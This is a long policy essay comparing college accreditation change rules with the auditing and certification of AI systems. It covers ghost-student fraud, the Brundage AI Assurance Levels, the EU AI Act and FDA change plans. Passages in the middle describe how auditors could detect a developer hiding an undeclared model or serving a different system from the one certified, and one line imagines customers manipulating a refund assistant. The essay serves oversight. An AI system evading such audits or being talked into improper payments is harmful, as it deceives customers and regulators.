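### Activity records, outside data and unannounced calls

An identity check confirms that a person exists but not that the person is studying. The U.S. Department of Education's *Fraud in Postsecondary Distance Education Programs* (2011) advised colleges to look for groups of students who used the same internet or email address. It also suggested paying aid in smaller installments, or withholding it until a student had completed a graded exam or submitted a paper.

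The Inspector General's 2014 audit found that eight colleges had paid nearly $222 million to more than 42,000 online students who earned no credits in a payment period. Many may have been honest students who fell ill, failed or lost interest. Paying later would have reduced the loss whether or not the students were honest, but a poor student may need the money for rent in the first week of term. Shared addresses can also be innocent, because two sisters may use the same laptop and dozens of students may use the same library.

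Matching against outside data burdens honest students less, because most never know it has happened. The Department says that closer data-sharing with the Social Security Administration has saved more than $30 million by stopping payments to dead people. The U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General (2026) compared students with the parents named on their applications and found 12,026 student identities linked to 1,991 parent identities, about six students per parent, with no likely family connection. Almost $3.5 million in aid was at risk. The camera check covers only students, so it could not replace this kind of comparison. A match can still be wrong, and someone listed as dead by mistake may have trouble proving they are alive.

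Unusual patterns in aid data also led the Justice Department to charge five people in October 2026, according to TechSpot's *"Ghost students" stole millions in federal aid* (2026). A roommate reported one of the defendants, who has pleaded not guilty, so a well-publicized tip line is worth having too.

Accreditors could also contact students unannounced. Suppose an accreditor picks 30 students at random from a college's enrollment list and calls each of them by video to ask about their course. If a tenth of the students on the list were invented, the accreditor would have a 96 percent chance of picking at least one of them. Recognizing an invented student would be harder, because some real students would also ignore a call from a stranger or suspect a scam. The accreditor could tell all students at the start of each year that it might call, explain how to confirm that a call is genuine, and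 look further into anyone it couldn't reach.

Accreditors currently do little to detect fraud. They must review a college's policies for verifying identity, but the Inspector General found in 2014 that they had minimal or no responsibility for monitoring compliance with the student aid rules. An accreditor could confirm that a college issues passwords without checking whether its students are real. The government has the aid records and the accreditor knows the courses, so a sample that combined both would reveal more than either alone.

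### False reports and certificates for AI

A company can mislead customers about its AI system with a certificate from an unapproved certifier, much as a diploma mill does with an invented accreditor. For a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, the customer can ask which national accreditation body oversees the certifier, then confirm with that body that it has approved the certifier for this standard. The customer should also ask the certifier whether the certificate is still valid and which parts of the company it covers, because a genuine certificate for a subsidiary's customer-service team doesn't cover the parent company's medical software.

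An unapproved assessor may still do good work. For instance, evaluation groups that test frontier models are not accredited certifiers, but that alone doesn't make their reports fake. An assessor deceives people when it claims an approval it doesn't have.

Copied reports are harder for customers to detect, because an approved auditor can put a real signature on work it never did. Suppose an auditor sends the same report to 40 clients and changes only the names. Each client sees one plausible document, and only somebody who can compare the reports will notice that they all list the same two minor faults. The overseer of auditors should have access to all the reports and compare them. It should require an explanation for identical findings, though identical descriptions of method are normal.

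Random re-checks of the tests would also catch an auditor that never ran them. To check the rest of the work, the overseer can ask for interview notes and contact some of the people named in them. This would take honest auditors some time and give one more organization access to clients' confidential material, so the overseer needs strict rules on who may see it.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

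An honest auditor may still have relied heavily on what the developer told it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels that would show readers how much the auditor relied on the developer. The costs and dates below are their January 2026 estimates, and they call the costs very uncertain.

| Level | Length of the work | What the auditor still takes on trust | Cost | When it could be ready |
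|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| 2, moderate | Several months or more | That the areas sampled are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | That the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
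| 4, very high | Continuous | Very little, apart from flaws and methods of deception that experts don't yet know about | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

At level 1 the auditor tests one system through a connection that the company provides, reads some internal documents and interviews key staff. This can reveal dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its paperwork. At level 2 the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests, reads records of past decisions and asks staff in several departments how things work in practice. This can reveal that the company was careless or published only its best results.

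Neither level of audit is likely to catch deliberate fraud. Brundage and colleagues say this plainly, and anyone who issues a certificate should say it there too. If a company had secretly trained a second model, a level 2 auditor could make no mistakes and still miss it.

To reach level 3, an auditor would need to know about every major model the company trains, including undeclared ones. One way to find those is to account for the company's computing power. If its chips could have done 100 units of work in a month and its declared projects explain only 80, the auditor needs to find out whether the rest were idle, under repair or training something else. Doing this reliably across a large company is technically difficult. The auditor would also need full access to the inside of the models and to sensitive staff messages, without creating a new way for secrets to leak. Anthropic and the UK's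 AI Security Institute have tried a secure system for this kind of shared testing, but only on small models not in public use.

Level 4 is even harder because the auditor must allow for the company tampering with the monitoring itself. It would require records that reveal any alteration, checks on the chips, inspections at short notice and several audit teams that don't depend on one another. Governments would probably have to take part. The inspections have precedents in arms control, but much of the technology is unproven at the scale of a frontier developer. Money alone may not fix that by 2027, so the dates in the table look optimistic.

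### Matching the tested system to the one in use

Even a thorough audit is of little use to customers who are using a different system from the one audited. The difference may be innocent, such as when a developer corrects a bug, loosens a filter that blocks too many harmless questions, or gives the system a new tool. According to Brundage and colleagues, such modest changes can materially alter the risk, even when the underlying model stays the same.

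The audit report should therefore identify the whole configuration: the model version, its standing instructions, its filters, and the tools it can use. The auditor can record a digital fingerprint of the model file, a short code computed from its contents that changes if any of them change. The developer can then show that the file running on its servers has the same code. But somebody has to verify that the code came from those servers, and the code doesn't cover filters or tools stored outside the file.

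A second check is to compare how the tested and public versions behave. The auditor puts the same questions to both, using ordinary customer accounts for the public version. AI systems rarely give exactly the same answer twice, so the auditor has to compare rates over many questions. At level 2, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors develop statistical signatures of models for this comparison.

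Suppose the tested version refused 490 of 500 dangerous requests and the public version refused 450. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance if the two systems were the same. The auditor should ask the developer what changed and when, and tell customers that the certificate doesn't cover the public version until somebody has tested it. A close match would be reassuring but not conclusive, because two versions can respond alike to these 500 requests and differently to others. The auditor should repeat the comparison with new requests and at times the developer doesn't know in advance.

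If the developer won't explain a mismatch, the auditor shouldn't leave that part of the report blank. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, and that an independent body settle any dispute. Otherwise a company with something to hide would do better refusing to answer than answering truthfully.

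## Deciding which changes a college must have approved

An auditor can use a digital fingerprint to check whether a developer has altered a model. Accreditors have no equivalent check for colleges, which usually change slowly but can change a lot in the ten years between full reviews. A college might change owners, open six branches and move most of its teaching online. Accreditors therefore require colleges to apply for approval of substantive changes, which are changes too large for the existing accreditation to cover automatically. If an accreditor counts too many changes as substantive, colleges wait months for permission to do ordinary things, but if it counts too few, it may end up vouching for a college very different from the one it reviewed.

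### How a change gets approved

Suppose a small college that has taught only liberal arts degrees on campus wants to offer an online nursing degree. Federal rules list the changes for which an accreditor must require advance approval. One is adding a program that departs significantly from what the college offered, or how it taught, when the accreditor last evaluated it. The nursing degree departs in both ways. At a university that already taught dozens of health courses online, the same degree might not be a significant departure. The rule doesn't define "significant", so borderline cases depend on the accreditor's own policy.

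The list also covers a new mission, a new owner, a first graduate program, a new branch campus and the purchase of another college, according to Penn Hill Group. It includes every new "direct assessment" program, which is a competency-based program that doesn't count credit hours.

The college then applies to its accreditor, which largely decides what the application must contain. Federal rules are more specific about physical sites. A college planning a branch campus must submit a business plan, and the review of any new location covers academic control, faculty, facilities, student support, finances and planning. A good application for the online nursing degree would cover much the same topics, along with where students will get clinical practice and what the college will do if only 15 people enroll.

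An accreditor's commissioners can let its senior staff decide on new programs, some outsourcing, and sites where a college is teaching students from another that closed. The commissioners themselves must decide on changes of owner, new branch campuses and first graduate programs. A college could therefore start its first online degree without the commissioners voting on it.

In the text that the U.S. Department of Education published in August, the federal time limit on an accreditor's decision applies only when a college wants an outside organization to teach between 25 and 50 percent of a program. The accreditor must decide within 90 days, or 180 if significant circumstances require it. Penn Hill Group instead describes a general duty to decide within that time. The 90 days start when the accreditor has a "materially complete" request, so a missing budget can delay the start.

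For the nursing degree, the college has to follow its accreditor's timetable. According to AcademicJobs' *SACSCOC Accreditation Reforms*, the accreditor for the South wanted applications for staff-level review by January 1, 2026 for changes planned between July and December. A college hoping to open its program in late August had to apply almost eight months ahead.

Each approval has an effective date, from which accreditation covers the change. The accreditor can backdate it, but not to before it formally accepted the application or before it last refused the same change. If it accepts the nursing application on February 1 and approves it on May 20, accreditation can cover the program from February 1. Backdating protects students who enroll while the accreditor is deciding, if it then approves the change. Students who started in January would have begun before accreditation covered the program.

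### Approval, a report or neither

A college in good standing can make less important changes without prior approval and report them to its accreditor within 30 days. A college needs approval in advance for the same changes if it is on probation, has faced negative action from its accreditor in the past three academic years, or has only provisional certification, meaning the Education Department lets it take part in the aid programs on temporary terms. The table shows the rules that apply until July 2027.

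| Change | College in good standing | College on probation or similar |
|---|---|---|
| New program unlike the existing ones | Approval | Approval |
| Existing program moves to a new delivery method | Report within 30 days | Approval |
| Revisions adding up to 25 percent or more of a program | Report within 30 days | Approval |
| Outside organization teaches up to 25 percent of a program | Report within 30 days | Approval |
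| Third or later additional location, if the college has shown it can manage several | Report within 30 days | Approval |
| Smaller revisions, such as a new textbook | No federal requirement | No federal requirement |

Suppose two colleges each want to move an existing accounting degree online in September. The first is in good standing, so it can start teaching and send its accreditor a report by early October. The second is on probation because it is running out of money, and it needs approval before its first online class. The second college may be rushing online because it needs the tuition, and it would have more trouble recovering if the move went badly.

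The difference in treatment is sensible, but it depends on someone having already noticed that a college is in trouble. A badly run college with a clean record can make the same change and report it afterwards. The accreditor can then ask questions or send visitors, but students will already have enrolled.

### When online teaching needed approval

The federal list includes a departure in "method of delivery" but doesn't define how much online teaching counts as one. For years, under the Department's guidance, a college needed its accreditor's approval once half of its courses were online, half of its students were studying online, or students could take half of a program online. Crossing this threshold led to a review, whereas a college that crossed the older 50 percent limits lost its federal aid.

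The Department of Education's *Student Assistance General Provisions, The Secretary's Recognition of Accrediting Agencies* (2019) set out the current list of changes, which took effect in July 2020. In 2021 the Department withdrew the guidance on the half-way threshold. Without that guidance, a college that had never taught online could need approval for a single online course. The Department restored the threshold in 2023.

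To see what difference this made, imagine a college with 2,000 students that has never taught online. Its business degree has 40 courses and 300 students, and the college plans to put five of those courses online each year, starting with one in accounting.

| Step | Half-way threshold (before 2021, and again from 2023) | No threshold (2021 to 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| First course online | No approval | Approval could be necessary |
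| 19 of 40 courses online | No approval | Already reviewed at the first course |
| 20th course online, in the fourth year | Approval | Already reviewed at the first course |

The one-course trigger brings in the accreditor before the college has spent much money or enrolled many students. But a review of one accounting course reveals little about whether the college can run an online degree. The trigger would also produce many applications. If an accreditor had 200 member colleges and each applied once, its staff would have 200 single courses to review and less time for a college that was moving everything online.

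The half-way trigger produces fewer, more useful reviews, but they come late. By the fourth year the business school has hired staff and bought software, and many students have arranged their jobs around online classes. Refusing approval at that point would hurt the people the accreditor was trying to protect, so it would probably ask for improvements instead.

A college can also stay just under the threshold. If it put 19 of the 40 courses in every degree online, 47.5 percent of its teaching would be online, and neither the course test nor the program test would apply. The student test might apply, depending on who counts as an online student. If anyone taking an online course counted, a single compulsory online writing course could put the college over the threshold.

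An accreditor could get most of the benefit of both versions by asking for a one-page notice with the first online course and a full application before any program becomes half online. The notice would let the accreditor ask early about technical help or identity checks without making the college wait.

The half-way threshold, which calls for approval, still conflicts somewhat with the rule that a college in good standing need only report a new delivery method for an existing program. The two fit together best if a college's first large move online counts as a departure for the whole college and later moves count as routine. The accreditor for the South seems to treat later moves roughly this way. AcademicJobs reports that the accreditor asks only for notification when a college that is not under restriction adds a delivery method to an existing program and offers at least half the program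 that way.

### Buying a college that already has accreditation

A company that wants to run a college can avoid most of the wait for accreditation by buying one that already has it.

In 2005 Bridgepoint Education, a San Diego company, bought the Franciscan University of the Prairies, a struggling Catholic college in Clinton, Iowa, with about 300 students. The company renamed it Ashford University and used it to offer online degrees across the country. By 2010 Ashford had more than 70,000 students, nearly all of them online. Its accreditor, the Higher Learning Commission, had renewed its accreditation in 2006, before most of that growth.

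Senator Tom Harkin held a hearing on Bridgepoint in March 2011. Committee staff found that more than 60 percent of the students who had enrolled in the company's bachelor's programs in 2008–09 had left by September 2010. Some of those departures may reflect the students Ashford attracted rather than its teaching, but Ashford was now enrolling such students by the tens of thousands.

In 2012, after Ashford had grown, a second accreditor turned it down, partly because too many students left and too few of its faculty were full-time. This accreditor, the WASC Senior College and University Commission, which accredits colleges in the West, approved Ashford a year later, after the university made changes. The rejection suggests that a full review during the years of growth could have found these problems sooner.

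The list of substantive changes covers the sale of a college and the addition of unfamiliar programs, but not growth in enrollment, so it didn't guarantee that a growing college would be reviewed. A college has to tell its accreditor within 30 days if it opens a third classroom site for 40 students, but adding 4,000 students to an existing online program isn't on the list.

Federal law requires a visit within six months of a change of ownership. By then, visitors can find out whether the new owner has dismissed the faculty, but they can't yet see what the owner will build. In the fall of 2005, for example, visitors to the college in Clinton, Iowa, would have found it still small.

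Each accreditor must define when a college's changes are extensive enough to require a new comprehensive evaluation, and could include enrollment growth in that definition. If the Higher Learning Commission had required an evaluation each time enrollment grew fivefold, Ashford would have faced one at 1,500 students, another at 7,500 and a third at 37,500. Because a full review can take more than two years, the commission would also have needed to cap enrollment until it finished each one. A good college with a popular program would dislike the cap, but it would give an owner who wanted to grow a strong reason to cooperate.

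A college may close if its accreditor refuses to approve a sale. In 2010 investors wanted to buy Dana College, a small Lutheran college in Nebraska. The Higher Learning Commission would not extend its accreditation to the new owners, partly because their interest in online programs departed from the college's mission as a residential liberal arts college. Dana closed that summer. The commission may have prevented another Ashford, or it may have closed a college that the investors would have run well. Approving the sale with a limit on online enrollment for the first few years would have been a reasonable compromise, if the investors had accepted it.

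### Handing the work to another company

A company can profit from a college's accreditation without owning the college. In December 2020 the University of Arizona took over Ashford through a separate non-profit. The former owner, by then called Zovio, stayed on as a contractor and continued to recruit students for a share of the revenue. Companies that build and market online degrees for colleges are called online program managers.

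Federal rules limit how much of a program a college can hand over to an organization outside the federal aid system. In a degree of 40 equal courses, a college in good standing can hand over up to 10 and only has to report it. For 11 to 19 courses, it needs its accreditor's approval. If the outside organization teaches 20 or more, the program doesn't qualify for federal aid.

Because these limits apply to each program separately, a college can outsource a great deal without approval. Suppose a university has 30 degrees, each with 40 courses that no other degree uses. It could have one company teach ten courses in every degree, 300 in all, and would only have to report the arrangements. Another university that outsourced 11 courses in a single 40-course degree would need approval.

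The limits also apply only to teaching. Suppose a company pays for a degree's advertising, phones the applicants, runs the website and advises students who fall behind, while the college's own professors teach every class. The outsourced share of teaching is zero, even if the company keeps half the tuition. A college could therefore change almost everything about how it finds and supports students without having to report it under the outsourcing rules.

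Recruitment matters because colleges often pay for it with a share of tuition. Federal rules ban paying recruiters for each student they sign up, but guidance from 2011 allowed this arrangement if a company provided recruitment as part of a larger package of services. The company then earns more from each additional student, as a recruiter on commission would. Professors may still decide whom to admit, but the college might find it hard to reject many applicants if the contract depends on enrollment.

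A good argument for these contracts is that they let a college without spare money offer an online degree, which costs a lot to set up. The company pays those costs in exchange for a share of future tuition, and it bears much of the loss if the degree fails. Neither the existence of such a contract nor the size of the company's share shows that students are worse off.

An accreditor should still know when an outside company recruits a college's students for a share of tuition. It could ask to see the contract and listen to a sample of recruitment calls. The federal list of changes that need approval is a minimum, so accreditors may require approval for these contracts even though the outsourcing limits don't cover them. If they did, they would need to look at more than the percentage of courses outsourced. Most importantly, they would need to check whether the college can reject weak applicants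 without breaking the contract, and whether it could go on teaching if the company went bankrupt.

### What the October 2026 rule keeps and removes

The federal list gets shorter in July 2027. The final rule, which the Department published on October 30, 2026, follows its August draft. Under that text, accreditors must still approve new programs that depart from a college's existing offerings or delivery methods, first graduate programs, new branch campuses, and outsourcing of between 25 and 50 percent of a program. Four things change:

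- **Nothing to approve or report.** The federal rule will no longer cover a change in an existing program's delivery method, revisions adding up to 25 percent or more of a program, or courses that a college shortens or adapts for people who have learned through work or military service.
- **A report instead of approval.** A college in good standing can substantially increase the credits it awards, or change how it measures students' progress, and tell its accreditor within 30 days. A college on probation still needs approval.
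- **Fewer ownership reviews.** A change in ownership or legal status needs approval only if control of the college changes too.
- **Prison education.** Accreditors must approve a college's first prison program at each of its first two additional prison locations, and its first by a new delivery method. Another federal regulation already called for this.

The Department also deleted a phrase that applied the list to "high-impact, high-risk changes". That phrase gave accreditors a basis in federal rules for reviewing a dangerous but unlisted change. They can still review such changes under their own policies, but federal rules now require them to review only the changes on the list.

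The Department wants to reduce paperwork and waiting, and to leave more decisions to accreditors. It says the deletions will remove barriers to "new models of education" and that the Higher Education Act doesn't require the details it is removing. The part of the Act it cites is indeed about regular inspections and well-trained reviewers, not a list of changes. For a college in good standing, the deleted report on delivery methods couldn't prevent a change, because the college filed it afterward. Moving a course online has also become ordinary for colleges since the pandemic.

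This reasoning doesn't work as well for colleges in trouble. Until July 2027, the college on probation that wants to move its accounting degree online to bring in tuition has to get its accreditor's approval first. Under the new list, it won't need approval for the change in delivery method or have to report it. The Department justified the deletions as a group, as a way to reduce burden, and didn't explain why a college on probation should have the same freedom as any other. It could have dropped the reporting requirement for healthy colleges and kept the approval requirement for the rest.

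The new rule also treats similar colleges differently. A college that creates an online business degree may need approval because the program is new, while a college that moves its existing business degree online does not need it. To avoid review, a college could open a new degree on campus in a subject close to what it already teaches, then move it online a year later.

Two things may limit this. The first is the half-way threshold in the 2023 guidance. It isn't in the list, before or after the change, so the Department will have to explain whether it still applies to an existing program that moves online. The second is that the list still includes any substantial change in a college's mission. An accreditor could reasonably decide that a residential college has changed its mission when most of its students never visit, though the college might argue that its mission was always to educate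 people and that only the method had changed.

The looser rule on credits could also make it easier for a college to inflate them, as American InterContinental University did. From July 2027, a college in good standing can raise its credits and report the change afterwards. An accreditor that reads the report promptly could still order the college to reverse the change, but students may already have borrowed against the extra credits.

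Accreditors will also have to do fewer inspections. Current rules require them to visit a sample of the additional locations run by a college with more than three, and to visit some new locations within six months, for example when the college has three or fewer or is under a warning. The new rule drops both requirements. It keeps the six-month visit to a new branch campus or after a change of ownership, but doesn't allow the accreditor's staff to carry it out alone. It also requires the college to document that it has the money, faculty and facilities for a new location, instead of requiring the accreditor to assess them, although a college that wants to open a site has a reason to overstate its resources.

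Accreditors have to decide fairly soon how much of the old list to keep. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Adds Reviews of Campus Academic Freedom and Intellectual Diversity Policies* (2026) reports that they can adopt the new standards from January 1, 2027, six months before the rule takes effect. Cherukuri's *Columbia’s accreditor to review standards after Department of Education finalizes accreditation rule* (2026) reports that the Middle States accreditor has announced a review of its standards. Accreditors may keep policies stricter than the federal minimum, but the rule also directs them to avoid unnecessary burdens on colleges and makes it easier for a dissatisfied college to leave its accreditor.

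An accreditor worried about losing members could drop the reports that healthy colleges file but still require colleges on probation to get approval before moving a program online. That would preserve the most useful part of the old rule without adding work for the colleges the accreditor most wants to keep.

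## Setting change rules for AI systems

Accreditors have until July 2027 to decide which changes they still want colleges to report. An assessor that certifies an AI system needs a similar list of reportable changes, but the system may change every few weeks, sometimes because of a decision at another company. The assessor will fall behind within months if it tries to approve every change in advance, but if it reviews none of them, its certificate will soon describe a version that is no longer in use.

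### What can change after certification

Suppose a software company builds a customer-service assistant for an online shop, using a model from a third company. The assistant answers questions about orders and returns, and the shop's employees handle all refunds. After an assessor certifies the assistant, at least seven things could change.

| What changes | Example | Closest college equivalent |
|---|---|---|
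| Model | The developer moves to a newer version | New instructors for an existing course |
| Instructions | The developer rewrites the guidance on angry customers | A revised syllabus |
| Tools and permissions | The assistant can issue refunds | A new delivery mode |
| Human supervision | Employees stop approving each refund | A new delivery mode |
| User group | Customers start writing in Spanish | Students with different preparation |
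| Scale | Conversations rise from 20,000 a month to 200,000 | Rapid growth in enrollment |
| Outside supplier's component | The model's supplier alters or withdraws it | Outsourced teaching |

Changes to permissions and supervision most closely resemble a change of delivery mode. A college that moves a degree online can keep the same syllabus and instructors, but it loses the campus routines that showed whether students were there. Similarly, the assistant could keep the same model when it gains the power to issue refunds, but a mistake that used to misinform one customer would now cost the shop money. Once employees stopped approving refunds, nobody could catch the mistake before the shop paid.

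The other changes can do just as much harm, since a trick that failed on the old model might work on a newer one. But an assessor can often check them by repeating existing tests. A new deployment mode needs new tests, because before the assistant could make payments, nobody had a reason to test whether a customer could persuade it to pay twice.

Existing checks concentrate on the model. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a finding that 57.3 percent of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3 percent target the full system. But five of the seven changes in the table can happen without any change to the model.

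Davis and colleagues also use the Boeing 737 MAX to show what can happen when a component changes and the people supervising it aren't prepared. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators reported that control software went into service without adequate review and that pilots lacked training in countering its errors. The stakes in a shop would be much smaller, but employees there may also need training when a new model makes different mistakes.

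A supplier can also force a change suddenly. The Argentine financial company Belo lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. A shop in that position would have to switch off its assistant or install another model the same day, so its change rules need to cover emergencies.

### The EU's test for a substantial modification

The EU's AI Act has a detailed legal test for changes to high-risk systems, though the rules that depend on it do not apply yet. A change is a "substantial modification" if the developer did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains how this might work and recommends keeping routine updates outside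 the rule. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are members of CERRE and supported the series that includes the paper.

The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if only the system's current user will keep using it. There is an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to such a system don't count as substantial modifications if the developer specified them at the time of the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. A hiring tool could therefore adjust its rankings after each month's applications without a new assessment, provided that the developer had already set and assessed the limits of the adjustment.

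Many products built on large language models don't learn in this way. Their developers replace the whole model from time to time, so they would have to show that they had foreseen or planned the replacement. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory note to the Act, also sets a lower threshold than the definition, referring to any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. The word "may" matters because developers often can't tell whether a new model affects compliance until they have tested it.

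CERRE tries out the definition on software that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs in shops. If the employer also uses it to choose existing staff for promotion, feeds it their attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification. Four smaller changes are harder to classify:

- The employer uses the software for every job it advertises.
- It retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications.
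- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cutoff for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model, and the accuracy of the predictions changes significantly.

The last change looks the most serious, because every ranking depends on the model. The third is the easiest to overlook, since the employer could change who gets an interview without altering any code. Whether each change requires reassessment depends partly on what the first assessment anticipated. CERRE points out that this gives developers a strategic choice, because describing future changes broadly leaves fewer of them to reassess.

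Since the developer of a hiring tool assesses its own system, it also writes the plan for future changes, decides whether a change fits the plan, and reassesses the system if it doesn't. Authorities can challenge those decisions later, but no outsider has to read the plan before the product goes on sale.

An update to one AI system can also cause problems in another that nobody has changed. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterward. If the first system's developer recalibrated it within its approved plan, more patients might count as low-risk. The second system would then need worse readings before alerting a nurse about those patients, even though neither system had undergone a substantial modification.

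### When the EU rules apply

The high-risk requirements were due to apply in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and education, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market get a grace period that ends if their design changes significantly. A developer that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can generally keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements. If it makes a significant change to the design after the deadline, it must meet all of them, including the assessment.

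The EU's grace period spares developers from reworking old products, but it also rewards them for leaving those products alone. A developer that finds a way to make its tool fairer to older applicants might hold the improvement back if it counted as a significant design change. The EU could reduce this problem by letting developers keep the grace period when they make corrections that only lower a known risk.

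The same regulation strengthens the rules on suppliers. A company that substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system becomes legally responsible for it as the new provider. The original provider must supply documentation, disclose known failures and give the new provider access for testing, unless it clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one. Companies that supply components, which now expressly include AI models, for a high-risk system must agree in writing on the information and help they will provide. CERRE finds that the Act has few rules on how companies should tell one another about changes, so a shop or hospital would do well to put a notice period for changes in its contract.

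### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve changes to a device that uses AI before the manufacturer makes them. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer can submit a plan along with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what effect they could have. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

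The testing part of the plan covers four subjects, according to the contents list of the FDA's full guidance: managing data, retraining, evaluating performance and updating the device. Imagine software that looks for signs of pneumonia in adults' chest X-rays. Its maker plans to retrain it every three months with images from more hospitals. Its plan could work like this:

1. The maker sets aside 2,000 X-rays that it will never use for training.
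2. It retrains the software and tests the new version on those X-rays.
3. It releases the new version only if it finds at least as many cases as the old one, overall and separately for men, women and patients over 70.
4. It tells hospitals what has changed and keeps the old version ready in case something goes wrong.

The maker couldn't use this plan to extend the device to children's X-rays. Changes must match the authorized plan and stay within the device's intended use, Healthcare Dive reports. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) reports that the FDA also wants a plan to contain only a limited number of changes, so a maker can't ask for open-ended permission to improve the product.

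The FDA has already authorized plans under each of its main routes to market. This shows that regulators and companies can write them, but not that patients do as well as they would if the FDA reviewed every update. The approach should work best where testers know the right answer. A radiologist can confirm whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, but nobody can list in advance everything a new general-purpose model might do for a customer. For the shop's assistant, a plan could cover routine model updates that pass fixed tests, but it should not cover new powers.

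### Certificates that state when they lapse

A plan approved in advance deals with changes that the developer expects. Brundage and colleagues propose a way to deal with the rest. They want audit findings to state the conditions under which they are valid, and to lapse automatically when an important condition no longer holds. The certificate for the shop's assistant might list these:

- The assistant runs on the model version named in the certificate, or on a later one that has passed the agreed tests.
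- Employees approve every refund.
- Customers write in English.
- The assistant handles no more than 40,000 conversations a month.
- Its test results stay within one percentage point of those in the certificate.
- The assessor keeps receiving the monitoring data.

Reviews after major releases or serious incidents would show whether these conditions still hold. Between reviews, continuous monitoring would track the assistant's behavior and check whether its settings still match those the auditor saw.

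CDEI, the UK government's former AI ethics center, observed that more detailed cybersecurity certifications tend to stay valid for less time. A certificate for one exact version of a model may be out of date at the next release. One that covers only the developer's procedures could last for years, but the shop couldn't use it to find out whether customers can cheat the assistant. The assessor could issue both, with the procedures due for review every year and the findings about the assistant tied to the conditions above.

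Automatic lapsing can also end a certificate when nothing has changed. Suppose the assistant consistently gets 98 percent of test questions right, and software asks it 500 new ones each day. Luck alone would push the score below 97 percent about once every three weeks, and the certificate would lapse. With 5,000 questions a day, this would almost never happen. A failed test should also lead to a second test on the same day before the certificate lapses.

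A change should end a certificate's coverage only where it undermines the findings. If customers start writing in Spanish, the findings about English are still sound, so the certificate should lapse only for Spanish conversations. If the assistant starts issuing refunds without approval, the shop can't rely on any of the findings about money.

### Why a 90-day review falls behind

Suppose a developer finishes a new version of its model every six weeks and an assessor takes 90 days to review each one. Federal rules give accreditors up to 90 days to decide on some outsourcing.

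| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer submits version 1 |
| 42 | Version 2 is ready |
| 84 | Version 3 is ready |
| 90 | The assessor approves version 1 |

If the developer finishes a new version every 42 days and has to wait 90 days for approval, two newer versions are already waiting when customers get version 1. Separate teams of reviewers for each version wouldn't solve this, because versions 3 and 4 would be waiting when version 2 won approval on day 132. On average, about 2.1 versions (90 divided by 42) would be under review at once.

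With only one team, the backlog grows by nearly five versions a year, because the developer finishes almost nine and the team can review four. If the team skipped to the newest version after each review, it would examine about every second version, and each approved version would be about six months old by the time the team approved its replacement.

If the developer could instead release each version while the review continued, every approval would apply to a version that customers had already stopped using. For example, customers would stop using version 1 on day 42, and the assessor would approve it on day 90.

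The number of versions under review at once depends on how often the developer releases them. A release every twelve weeks would put about one version under review at a time, and a release every two weeks would put more than six. An assessor should use the dates in the developer's own release records, including changes to instructions and tools, which may be far more frequent than new models.

Hiring more reviewers would clear the backlog but not shorten the wait, so most changes need a shorter review. Suppose two of the nine versions each year add important new capabilities and need 90 days of review each, while the other seven need ten days each. One team could do those 250 days of work in a year, although it would sometimes have to interrupt a long review for a short one. EU product guidance supports this approach. According to CERRE, a company that substantially modifies a product doesn't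 have to repeat tests on the parts the modification doesn't affect.

### A change table for a refund assistant

The shop now wants its assistant to propose refunds for an employee to approve, and later to issue them on its own. Customer refunds aren't among the high-risk uses in the European Commission's *AI Act*, which include sorting job applications and scoring people for loans. The change rules would therefore have to come from the terms of the certificate. They could use four tiers:

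- **Monitoring.** The developer records the change and runs the agreed tests, and the assessor can see the results.
- **Notice.** The developer also tells the assessor by the day of release, but doesn't wait for an answer.
- **Advance approval.** The assessor has ten days to check whatever the change affects.
- **Full review.** The assessor has up to 90 days to examine the whole system, and the shop keeps using the old version meanwhile.

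The thresholds below compare the assistant with the version in the last full review, and the test has 5,000 questions.

| Change | Developer in good standing | Developer with a recent failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording in the instructions, with no new powers | Monitoring | Notice | Usually minor, and tests should reveal surprises |
| Newer version of the same model, with every score within one point | Notice | Advance approval | The tests cover most of what could change |
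| Another supplier's model, or any score more than one point lower | Advance approval | Full review | Old results say little about the new model |
| Assistant proposes refunds and employees approve each one | Advance approval | Full review | Money is involved, but a person can stop a mistake |
| Assistant issues refunds of up to $50 without approval | Full review | No application for 12 months after the failure | Nobody sees a mistake before it costs money |
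| Daily limit on all refunds rises by more than half | Advance approval | Full review | The limit caps the loss from a single fault |
| New language or a new age group | Advance approval | Advance approval, and employees read the first 500 conversations | The earlier tests may not apply |
| More than twice as many conversations | Notice | Advance approval | Rare faults occur more often |
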